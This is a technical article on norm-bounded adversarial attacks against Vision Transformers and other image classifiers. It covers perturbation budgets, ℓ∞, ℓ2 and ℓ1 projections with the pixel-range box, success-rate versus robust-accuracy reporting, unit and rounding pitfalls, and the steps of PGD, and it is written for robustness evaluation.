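# Norm-bounded adversarial attacks on Vision Transformers: projection, perturbation budgets, success rates and visibility

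## Vision Transformers, adversarial images and the idea of a budget

An adversarial image is a picture altered to make an image-recognition model assign it to the wrong class. The alteration is usually small, often too small for a person to notice. The attacker calculates it from a model rather than adding random noise. Neural networks of many designs are vulnerable to such images, including the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them with attention, a mechanism that lets every part of the picture influence every other part.

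Researchers measure this weakness by setting a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make to an image, and counting how many images the attacker can get the model to misclassify within that budget. The resulting success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

### One image through a ViT

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the Vision Transformer (ViT) as an alternative to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which then dominated image recognition. CNNs scan an image with small filters that each cover a few neighbouring pixels. The ViT uses the Transformer, a design for processing text, with as few changes as possible, and takes pieces of an image as input in place of words.

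A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An ordinary image file stores each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts them between 0 and 1. One step of the original scale, called a grey level, then equals 1/255, or about 0.0039.

ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with 16-pixel patches, cuts this photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values. The model multiplies each patch's 768 values by the same learned matrix to produce a vector called a token. In ViT-B/16 the token also has 768 entries, but only by coincidence, since the "Large" model turns the same patches into tokens with 1,024 entries. The model then adds a learned position embedding to each token, which marks the patch's position in the picture, and puts one extra token, the class token, at the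 front of the sequence.

These 197 tokens pass through twelve blocks, each with an attention step and a feed-forward step. For attention, the model computes three shorter vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. Token i then receives a weighted average of the values of all tokens, with weights

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the query and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. ViT-B/16 does this twelve times in parallel in each block, with vectors of length 64, and merges the results. The feed-forward step treats each token separately: a small network widens it to 3,072 numbers and brings it back to 768. The model adds the output of each step to what went in.

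Attention has no built-in limit on distance. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads cover much of the image even in the lowest layers. A change to one corner patch can therefore affect every other token within the first block, whereas in a CNN that usually takes several layers.

After the last block, a final layer converts the class token into one score per class. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in many of these studies, has 1,000 classes. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts the model's 86 million weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image's 150,528 pixel values to raise it.

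### What the attacker wants and knows

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises anyone who tests a model to first state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the particular wrong class that the attacker chose. The difference is large on ImageNet, where many classes are closely related. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) observed in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that an untargeted attack there may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. They therefore also targeted the class that the model had rated least likely, which produced mistakes such as classifying a dog as an airplane. Early work on ViTs reported untargeted success rates, which are more favorable to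 the attacker.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can use them to compute gradients. The gradient here is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, acknowledges in its taxonomy of attacks that white-box access is a very strong assumption, but says the main reason to study it is to consider the worst case. An attacker without the weights can query the model and use its answers, or compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it also works on the target. Carlini and colleagues note that a model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands these weaker ones, but the reverse does not hold.

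### The problem in symbols

Write x for the original image, y for its true class, δ for the perturbation (the difference between the attacked image and the original) and ε for the perturbation budget. The untargeted attacker wants to

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

L is the model's loss. The first condition keeps the attacked image inside the norm ball, the set of all images within distance ε of the original. Most studies of ViTs measure this distance with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, a value of 100 out of 255 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and all 150,528 values may change by that much at once.

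The second condition keeps the result a valid picture. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) calls this a "box constraint", a term from optimisation. A pixel at grey level 3, for example, can fall only to 0, whatever the budget. Some papers do not state this condition. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) includes both conditions in its targeted version, where the attacker minimises the loss for a chosen class instead of maximising the loss for the true one. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes a step along the gradient and then moves the image back to the nearest allowed point.

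The value of ε also depends on the scale of the pixel values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives ε as 0.007 for a change of one grey level, because the network converted pixels to a different range. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same change is 0.0039.

Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why changes this small can matter. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values, and every weight has size 0.01. Random changes of one grey level up or down mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.015. If the attacker instead matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, the changes all add up and the score moves by 5.9. A ViT is not a weighted sum, but they argued that neural networks behave linearly enough over short distances for small changes to add up in the same way.

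The attacker wants the model to predict a wrong class, and the loss is only a proxy for that. With 1,000 classes, a loss above 6.9 guarantees an error, because the true class then has a probability below 1 in 1,000 and some other class must have a higher one. The answer is guaranteed to be correct if the loss is below 0.69. Between these values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

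### Why there is a limit

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the norm bound as the field's proxy for visual similarity: if the change is small enough, the picture still shows the same thing, and a different answer is a mistake. The proxy is rough. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but can change a value at a sharp edge by 200 grey levels. A large budget, meanwhile, can allow changes that destroy the content. Kurakin and colleagues found that their one-step attack made images unrecognisable at high budgets, and they kept their later experiments to 16 grey levels or less, where the change looked like slight noise if it was visible at all.

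The other reason for fixing ε is to compare models under the same perturbation limit. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that unconstrained attackers can typically get past any defence, so a test without a bound cannot rank one model above another.

The relevance of norm-bounded testing to security is disputed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that real attackers seldom need to stay close to a given original. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or film it off a television screen, and viewers will tolerate the result. NIST describes a supporting case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain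 and found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring rather than by optimisation. Carlini and colleagues accept that the threat model is highly limited, but reply that a model that fails inside a small norm ball will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. That seems right, so a high success rate at a small ε counts heavily against a model, while a low rate is only weak evidence that it is secure.

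### The perturbation budget and the iteration budget

The perturbation budget determines which images the attacker may submit, and the iteration budget, the number of gradient steps the attack may take, determines how thoroughly the attacker can search among them. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet with ε = 0.062, about 16 grey levels. A single gradient step left 23.1% of the images correctly classified. PGD, which takes many steps, left none. Both attacks used the same norm ball, so the 23.1% accuracy after one step was due to a weak search rather than a robust model.

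Measured robustness is an upper limit on true robustness, because a failed attack does not prove that the ball contains no adversarial image, and an exact answer is usually computationally infeasible for networks of practical size. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking each budget separately. Raising ε should raise the success rate until, at very large values, the model does no better than guessing. If the attack had already converged, doubling the number of steps should not change the result.

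The two budgets can also be confounded. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by one grey level per step and increased the number of steps with ε, from 10 steps at 8 grey levels to 20 steps at 16, so a larger perturbation budget also meant a longer search.

### Robust accuracy and success rate

Studies report their results in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The success rate is the share of originally correct images that the attack makes the model misclassify. If A is the clean accuracy, measured without any attack, and R the robust accuracy, then

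success rate = (A − R) / A.

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 20%. Out of 100 images, it classifies 80 correctly without an attack and 20 under attack. The attack succeeds on 60 of the 80, a success rate of 75%. The 20 images the model misclassified from the start lower its robust accuracy but don't count toward the success rate. An attack on a second model with a clean accuracy of 50% and the same robust accuracy would have a success rate of only 60%, even though both models classify 20 images correctly under attack. This matters for adversarial training, where the model learns from attacked images, because such training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

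The formula requires both accuracies to come from the same images, but published figures do not always meet this condition. Mahmood and colleagues attacked only images that the model had classified correctly, and defined robust accuracy as the share still classified correctly after the attack. Their 23.1% therefore means a success rate of 76.9%. With a clean accuracy of 80.3%, it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 18.5% over all images. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) measured clean accuracy on the full ImageNet test set but robust accuracy on 1,000 images. A sample of that size has a margin of error of up to about three percentage points, so a success rate calculated from their figures is approximate. Some papers also count an attack as successful whenever the prediction changes, even if the original prediction was wrong.

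### Where the method came from

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a target class and searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce it, without setting a budget. This got AlexNet, an early deep CNN, to label unrelated photographs as ostriches, with an average distortion of 0.0065, or about 1.7 grey levels. NIST credits Biggio and colleagues with finding a similar method independently in the same year. The search took a lot of computation, and in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which fixes ε and moves every pixel value by exactly that much, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step many times at a smaller size and clipped the image back into the allowed range after each one.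 Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this iteration as a case of PGD and started it from random points in the ball. On small images of digits and objects, 100,000 restarts per image ended at very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The first studies of ViTs followed in 2021, and their results seemed to conflict. Shao and colleagues found ViTs more robust than CNNs, while Mahmood and colleagues found them just as vulnerable.

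## The norm ball and the projection back into it

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is named for its projection, which moves the image back to the nearest allowed one after each step. The computation depends on the norm, and for two of the three common norms the quickest method leaves part of the perturbation budget unused.

A single pixel shows the differences. Its red, green and blue values are (0.20, 0.50, 0.99), and a gradient step would change them to (0.26, 0.47, 1.03). The proposed perturbation w is (0.06, −0.03, 0.04). The new blue value is above 1, the maximum for a valid image.

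### Three norms and their balls

The three norms measure a perturbation as follows:

- ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|
- ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|

The proposed perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.06, an ℓ2 norm of 0.078 and an ℓ1 norm of 0.13. For perturbations with three values, the ℓ∞ ball is a cube, the ℓ2 ball is round, and the ℓ1 ball is an octahedron whose corners lie on the axes.

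Under ℓ∞, each value can change by up to ε, so changing a pixel's red value doesn't reduce how much its green value can change. Under ℓ2 and ℓ1, ε limits the combined size of all the changes. Spreading the same total change over more values lowers its ℓ2 norm. For example, a change of 0.04 to one value has an ℓ2 norm of 0.04, but changes of 0.02 to two values have an ℓ2 norm of 0.028. The ℓ1 norm is 0.04 in both cases.

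The projection of a point onto a set is the point in the set closest to it in Euclidean distance, even when the set is an ℓ∞ or ℓ1 ball. There is always exactly one such point because the balls and the image box are convex. The ball stays centred on the original image throughout the attack, so the total perturbation after projection cannot exceed ε, however many steps the attack takes.

### Clip, rescale, subtract

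Leave the valid pixel range aside for the moment. For ℓ∞, the squared distance between w and a candidate δ is a sum with one term per value, and the ball only requires each δᵢ to lie between −ε and ε. The attacker can minimise each term on its own, by keeping wᵢ if it is within the limits and taking the nearer limit if it is not:

δᵢ = min(ε, max(−ε, wᵢ)).

This operation, called clipping, changes the perturbation to (0.0314, −0.03, 0.0314) at a radius of 8/255, or about 0.0314. It also changes the perturbation's direction, because the red change was twice as large as the green one and is now almost the same size.

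The ℓ2 projection keeps the direction and shortens the whole perturbation:

δ = w · min(1, ε / ‖w‖₂).

By the triangle inequality, every δ in the ball is at least ‖w‖₂ − ε away from w, and only w rescaled to length ε is that close. For ε = 0.05 and ‖w‖₂ = 0.078, the scaling factor is 0.05 / 0.078 = 0.64, and the projection is (0.038, −0.019, 0.026).

The ℓ1 projection takes more work. Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, derive it for a perturbation outside the ball. They show that the closest point lies on the surface of the ball and that no value changes sign, so only the sizes |wᵢ| matter. Taking an amount r off one value adds r² to the squared distance, which makes each further reduction of the same value more expensive. The total is smallest when every value that stays above zero has lost the same amount,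 a common threshold θ:

δᵢ = sign(wᵢ) · max(|wᵢ| − θ, 0).

To find θ, the algorithm sorts the sizes from largest to smallest, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, and computes θⱼ = (μ₁ + … + μⱼ − ε) / j for each j. This is the amount to subtract if exactly the j largest values remain nonzero. θ is the θⱼ for the largest j at which μⱼ is greater than θⱼ.

In the example, the sorted sizes are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03. At a radius of 0.08, θ₃ = (0.13 − 0.08) / 3 = 0.0167, which is less than 0.03, so all three changes stay nonzero and the result is (0.043, −0.013, 0.023). At a radius of 0.03, θ₃ would be 0.033, which is larger than the green change, so the projection sets that change to zero. It then applies θ₂ = 0.035 to the other two, and the result is (0.025, 0, 0.005). Because the projection sets small changes to zero, ℓ1 attacks tend to leave most of an image unchanged.

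Sorting d values takes on the order of d log d operations, and the rest is a single pass through the list. For an image of 150,528 values, sorting takes roughly 2.6 million comparisons, few compared with the billions of multiplications in one pass through ViT-B/16. Duchi and colleagues also give a version without sorting, which narrows down the threshold by picking values at random, as in a search for the median. Its expected time is proportional to d.

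*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) lists the three projections as standard results. Most other distances have no such formula. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) states that existing PGD methods do not apply to these distances, and uses a general constrained-optimisation solver instead. Fast projections are probably one reason so much testing uses these few norms.

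### The image box

The projection must also keep every pixel value in the valid range from 0 to 1, called the image box. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced the AutoAttack test suite, includes this constraint in the allowed set. Early attacks handled the two constraints in turn, projecting onto the ball and then clipping every value to the valid range. Liang and colleagues call this "lazy" projection.

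For ℓ∞, clipping to the norm ball and then to the valid pixel range gives the exact projection. Each condition restricts a value to an interval, and the two intervals overlap because both contain the original value xᵢ. Clipping to one and then the other therefore gives the nearest point in their intersection, which runs from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). Liang and colleagues prove this for either order. The example pixel becomes (0.231, 0.47, 1). Its blue value has risen by only 0.01 of the allowed 0.031, but the red and green values could not have used the remainder because ℓ∞ limits each value separately.

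The colour channels share one ℓ2 budget, so the projection reduces the red and green changes to make room for a blue change of 0.026. Clipping then cuts the blue change to 0.01. The result, (0.238, 0.481, 1), is still an allowed image, but its perturbation has norm 0.044, below the budget of 0.05. Liang and colleagues show that clipping the projected image into the box always gives an allowed image, because clipping moves values towards the original and cannot increase the norm.

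They also consider the reverse order, clipping first and then rescaling. In the example this gives (0.244, 0.478, 0.997) and uses the full 0.05, but it is not the closest allowed point either, because rescaling shrinks the blue change unnecessarily. Neither order is exact in general, but clipping first came much closer to the true projection in their tests.

*Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) states that the exact projection onto the intersection of the ball and the box has a closed form for ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0 (the number of changed values). For ℓ2, the attacker multiplies w by a single factor and clips the result into the box, choosing the factor so that the perturbation has norm ε after clipping. In the example, the factor is 0.73 instead of 0.64, and the result is (0.244, 0.478, 1).

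### The exact ℓ1 projection

In the example, clipping leaves more of the budget unused for ℓ1. The ball projection gave (0.043, −0.013, 0.023), and clipping reduces the blue change to 0.01. The absolute values now add up to 0.067, so a sixth of the 0.08 budget is unused.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, worked out the exact projection and an algorithm for it. Let γᵢ be the room that value i has in the direction of its proposed change: 0.80 for red, 0.50 for green and 0.01 for blue. Then

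δᵢ = sign(wᵢ) · max(0, min(|wᵢ| − λ, γᵢ)).

If the sizes add up to ε or less at λ = 0, λ stays at 0. Otherwise, λ is the value that makes them add up to exactly ε. As before, the formula subtracts a common amount, but now λ is chosen with each change capped at the available room. In the example, the blue change starts at its cap of 0.01, so the total at λ = 0 is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10. Raising λ at first shrinks only the red and green changes, and the total reaches 0.08 at λ = 0.01. The perturbation is (0.05, −0.02, 0.01), which uses the whole budget, and the image is (0.25, 0.48, 1).

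As λ rises, the change to each value has at most two turning points, where it drops below the cap and where it reaches zero. The algorithm sorts these points, up to 2d in all, and steps through them until the total falls to ε, so its running time is again proportional to d log d. Croce and Hein acknowledge that Wang and colleagues had already found the form of the solution, though without an algorithm or a complexity analysis.

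| Norm and radius | Onto the ball, then into the box | Budget used | Exact projection | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.031 | (0.231, 0.470, 1) | 0.031 | (0.231, 0.470, 1) | 0.031 |
| ℓ2, 0.05 | (0.238, 0.481, 1) | 0.044 | (0.244, 0.478, 1) | 0.05 |
| ℓ1, 0.08 | (0.243, 0.487, 1) | 0.067 | (0.250, 0.480, 1) | 0.08 |

Croce and Hein also prove that the two-stage method never produces an image farther from the original, in ℓ1 distance, than the exact projection is. Its image is strictly closer if the step left the ball, the projection onto the ball still has a value outside the pixel range, and the exact projection lies on the surface of the ball. The example meets all three conditions. They conclude that the two-stage method "hides" part of the allowed set from the attack.

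The exact projection and the two-stage method both leave an allowed image unchanged, so no allowed image is strictly out of reach. But attacks usually reach the surface of the ball by stepping outside it and being projected back, and the two-stage method tends to return them to the interior instead. Croce and Hein simulated this with random images and steps that changed different numbers of values. When a step changed fewer than 50 values, the exact projection returned images to the surface, while the two-stage method put them far inside. SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 attack by Tramèr and Boneh, changes 31 values per step on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs.

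### What the exact version gained

To measure the gain, Croce and Hein ran three ℓ1 attacks with both projections: SLIDE, the attack of Maini and colleagues, and their own ℓ1-APGD. They used two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, 1,000 images and 100 steps. The exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost every case. The improvement was slight for the two older attacks and larger for ℓ1-APGD, but Croce and Hein show it only as curves.

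The reported results compare whole attacks, so they don't isolate the effect of the exact projection. ℓ1-APGD also adapts its step size and the number of values it changes. It spends the first 60% of its steps in larger balls, first at three times the permitted radius and then at twice, and projects the result onto the permitted ball before the final phase. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 12, ℓ1-APGD lowered the robust accuracy of a model trained against ℓ2 attacks to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE. For a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the figures were 8.0% and 14.2%. On ImageNet at a radius of 60, ℓ1-APGD lowered the robust accuracy of two similarly trained models to 43.6% and 6.3%, compared with 44.7% and 11.5% for SLIDE.

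On one CIFAR-10 model, SLIDE lowered accuracy to 33.3%, while ℓ1-APGD lowered it only to 41.4%. That model had heavy gradient masking, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered its accuracy to 20.2%. Croce and Hein also had to use the exact projection in Square Attack, because its usual method of clipping into the box performed poorly for ℓ1.

These weaknesses had made some published models look more robust than they were. Maini and colleagues had reported robust accuracies of 54.0% and 53.0% at radius 12 for two of their models, but the ℓ1 version of AutoAttack reduced these to 46.8% and 46.5%. The choice of attack also mattered in adversarial training. A model trained with 10 steps of SLIDE remained robust against SLIDE, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero against ℓ1-APGD. Training with 10 steps of ℓ1-APGD instead gave a robust accuracy of 60.3%, compared with 51.9% for the next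 best model. Croce and Hein have no final explanation for this, but suspect that SLIDE's perturbations vary too little in how many values they change.

All of these models are CNNs. The geometry is the same for a ViT because the projection doesn't involve the model, but the size of the gain could differ. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the projection alone.

### Comparing radii across norms

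If every value of a 224 by 224 RGB image changes by the full 4/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 4/255 × √150,528, or about 6.1, and an ℓ1 norm of 4/255 × 150,528, or about 2,361. A radius of 0.5 would be very large in ℓ∞, where it lets every value change by half the pixel range. In ℓ2, the same radius allows a change of about a third of a grey level per value if the attacker spreads the change evenly over this image. In ℓ1, changing a single value by half the pixel range uses the whole budget.

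For n values, the norms satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖₂.

At equal radius, the ℓ1 ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. These inequalities give the radius at which one ball contains another, but not an equivalent budget. An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 6.1 to contain every perturbation of at most 4/255 per value, and at that radius it also contains perturbations that change 37 values by the full pixel range. An ℓ1 ball large enough to contain the same ℓ∞ perturbations allows 2,361 such changes, enough to turn three whole 16 by 16 patches from black to white.

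Croce and Hein give the usual radii for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ2 radius allows 2.3 grey levels per value and the ℓ1 radius about 1. If the ℓ1 change is concentrated instead, twelve values can cross the whole range. The box matters most for ℓ1 because an ℓ1 attack makes large changes to a few values, and large changes are more likely to run into 0 or 1.

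An ℓ2 or ℓ1 radius also depends on the size of the image. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.87 at 32 by 32 pixels, 6.1 at 224 by 224 and 10.4 at 384 by 384. Reusing an ℓ2 radius from small images on large ones therefore tests a much smaller change per value. The ℓ∞ radius does not depend on image size, so it makes studies with different input sizes easier to compare. The choice of ℓ∞ radius can still be arbitrary. Liang and colleagues looked for a rigorous reason for the common value of 0.03, found none, and suspect that the choice is purely empirical.

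### Standardised units

For many models, the software first standardises the pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1, by subtracting each colour channel's mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ. The usual ImageNet deviations are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. An attacker who sets ε to 8/255 after this step therefore allows a change of about 1.8 grey levels instead of 8. The red value in the example could then rise from 0.20 only to 0.207, not to the intended limit of 0.231. This mistake makes a model look far more robust than it is.

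*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026), a study of models that read images of gold-price data, gives the correct conversion. The budget and the step size are divided by σ, and the valid range becomes (0 − μ)/σ to (1 − μ)/σ. Failing to convert the range can cause a larger error than failing to convert the budget. With the usual ImageNet mean for blue, 0.406, clipping standardised values to between 0 and 1 lowers the example's blue value from 0.99 to 0.63, a change of 92 grey levels, which is far outside the ball.

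Other software uses other scales. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, found three in common ImageNet models:

- One implementation of Inception-v3, a CNN, shifts the pixel values to run from −0.5 to 0.5. A budget of 8/255 then means 8 grey levels, as intended.
- The version of the same model in Keras, a software library, runs from −1 to 1, and the same number means 4 grey levels.
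- For two other families of CNNs, Keras subtracts a mean but keeps the scale of 0 to 255, and 8/255 is about 0.03 of a grey level.

Dividing each channel by a different σ also stretches the ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls, so rescaling or subtracting a common threshold no longer gives the closest point. The distortion is small with the ImageNet standard deviations. The simplest way to avoid all of these errors is to make standardisation the first layer of the model and run the attack on values between 0 and 1, so that backpropagation converts the gradients.

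### Before or after resizing

A ViT usually takes images of a fixed size, so the software resizes a photograph before classifying it. Ma sets the budget on images already resized to 256 by 256 pixels. An attack at this stage perturbs exactly the values the model receives. If an attack perturbs the original file instead, the resizing mixes neighbouring pixels and can cancel changes of opposite sign.

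If software shrinks a 448 by 448 pixel photograph to 224 by 224 by averaging 2 by 2 blocks, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 stays valid, because no average can change by more than 4/255 if no value in the file does. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 radii do change. A uniform change of 4/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 12.2 in the file and 6.1 after shrinking, and its ℓ1 norm falls from 9,445 to 2,361. An ℓ2 radius of 6.1 in the file therefore allows a norm of at most about 3 at the model's input. Some resizing methods also use negative weights, which can make even an ℓ∞ perturbation grow slightly. A reported budget is incomplete without the image size at which it applied.

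### Rounding to 8 bits

PGD works with decimal numbers, but an ordinary 8-bit image file stores whole grey levels. If the original pixel values are whole grey levels, saving the image rounds away any change smaller than half a level. Ma tested budgets as small as a quarter of a level. At that budget, PGD attacked a CNN that read charts of technical indicators and lowered the correlation between its predictions and the outcomes from 0.08 to −0.999, so nearly every prediction was wrong. Saving those attacked charts as 8-bit files would restore the originals. The result shows how sensitive the model is to its numerical input, but not that anyone could send it such an image as an ordinary file.

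Bu and colleagues measured what rounding does to 20 published attack and verification tools, and 14 of them lost successes. Most of the ImageNet tests used 100 images and CNNs that are now old:

| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 23% |
| L-BFGS | 100% | 77% |
| Basic iterative method | 100% | 100% |

The first three attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. They stop just past the point where it changes, so a small disturbance can change it back. The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues repeats a sign step that changes pixel values by whole grey levels, so rounding does not alter the perturbation.

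*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the paper behind the Carlini–Wagner attack, describes the loss from rounding as slight. That description and the 10% figure can both be right. The paper counts a success only after rounding and, where necessary, repairs the image by changing one pixel value at a time, whereas Bu and colleagues ran the published tool on ImageNet with its default settings. The difference shows how much a success rate can depend on when the researcher checks the prediction.

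Rounding should have a much smaller effect on PGD at 4 or 8 grey levels. PGD keeps raising the loss inside a fixed ball instead of looking for the nearest misclassified image, and many of its changes end up at the full budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* notes that rounding rarely matters for a one-step attack with ε = 0.1, about 25 grey levels. Bu and colleagues list PGD among the affected methods because its random starting point is not a whole number of grey levels, but they did not test the white-box version.

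Rounding can also push an image out of the ball. A budget of 0.03 equals 7.65 grey levels, and a change of that size rounds to 8, or 0.0314. This cannot happen in ℓ∞ if ε is a whole number of grey levels and the original is an 8-bit image that has not been resized. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the default budget of 0.3 is 76.5 grey levels. After Bu and colleagues changed it to 76/255, FGSM no longer lost any successes to rounding.

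In ℓ2 and ℓ1, rounding to whole grey levels can push an image out of the ball even when the radius is a whole number. If every changed value differs from the original by 0.6 of a grey level, rounding increases each difference to 1 and both norms grow by two thirds. The attacker therefore has to measure the perturbation's norm again after rounding, and count a success only if the saved image is still inside the ball and the model still misclassifies it.

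## Choosing the step: direction, size, iterations and loss

Two attacks with the same norm ball and projection can differ greatly in strength. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a ViT-L/16 for CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, about 8 grey levels. The model still classified 56.3% of the images correctly after a single gradient step, 1.2% after PGD, and none after APGD, a version of PGD that sets the step size automatically. Besides ε, an attacker has to choose the direction and length of each step, the number of steps, and the loss that supplies the gradient.

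### The steepest direction

If g is the gradient of the loss and s is a short step, the loss rises by about

g · s = g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + gₙsₙ.

The steepest direction is the one that makes this sum largest for a step of length α. It depends on the norm that measures the length:

- **ℓ∞:** Every value may change by up to α. The term gᵢsᵢ is largest when sᵢ has size α and the same sign as gᵢ, so the step is α · sign(g). The loss rises by α‖g‖₁.
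- **ℓ2:** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · s is at most ‖g‖₂‖s‖₂, and it reaches that limit only if s points along g. The step is α · g/‖g‖₂, and the loss rises by α‖g‖₂.
- **ℓ1:** The changes may add up to α in total, so the attacker gains most by spending all of it on the value with the largest |gᵢ|. The loss rises by α‖g‖∞.

For g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and α = 0.01, the ℓ∞ step is (0.01, −0.01, 0.01) and raises the loss by 0.008. The ℓ2 step is (0.0091, −0.0037, 0.0018) and raises it by 0.0055. The ℓ1 step is (0.01, 0, 0) and raises it by 0.005.

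Changing one of 150,528 values at a time would take far too long, so ℓ1 attacks usually spread the step over the k values with the largest gradients. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes APGD with these three directions: the sign of the gradient, the normalised gradient and the top k coordinates.

The sign step ignores how large the gradient is, which helps when the gradient is tiny everywhere, but it moves a pixel value with almost no influence on the loss as far as the most important one. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) proposes a compromise based on AdaGrad, a training algorithm that scales each value's step by its past gradients. The paper presents the attack as an extension of PGD with guaranteed convergence. However, guarantees for AdaGrad usually assume a convex problem, and a ViT's loss is not convex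 in the pixel values.

### Why tiny changes add up

The ℓ∞ result is exact for a linear model. Let w · x + b be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class, so that the model makes a mistake when the result is positive. A perturbation δ adds w · δ. Leaving the image box aside, the most it can add within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is

ε‖w‖₁ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

and δ = ε · sign(w) achieves it. In the earlier example with 150,528 weights of size 0.01, ‖w‖₁ is 1,505, which gives the rise of 5.9 for one grey level.

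The sum has one term per pixel value, so at the same average weight, a 224 by 224 image gives the attacker 49 times the gain of a 32 by 32 image. But models with larger inputs may have smaller weights, so the real difference could be much smaller.

One-step FGSM is the best possible ℓ∞ attack against a linear model because the gradient is the same everywhere. PGD can do better against a ViT because the gradient changes as the image moves through the ℓ∞ ball, and PGD recomputes it at each step.

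### PGD step by step

For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a step size of α and T steps, PGD works as follows:

1. Add random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value, and clip the result to the image box.
2. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss.
3. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient for every pixel value.
4. Add α times the sign of the gradient to the image.
5. Project the image back into the norm ball and the image box.
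6. Check the new prediction, and save the image if the model misclassifies it.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until T steps are complete.
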